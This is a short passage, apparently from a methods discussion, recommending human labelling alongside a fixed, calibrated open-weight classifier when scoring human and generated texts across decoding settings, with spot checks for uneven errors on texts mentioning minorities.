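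Until a replacement exists, they recommend human labels where possible, alongside calibrated open-weight classifiers. Someone comparing decoding settings can save one version of such a classifier and score the human and generated texts together with it. People should then label a sample from both sets, including texts with low scores and texts that mention minorities, to check whether the classifier makes different mistakes on the two sets. Anyone who keeps the texts can score them again when a better tool appears.
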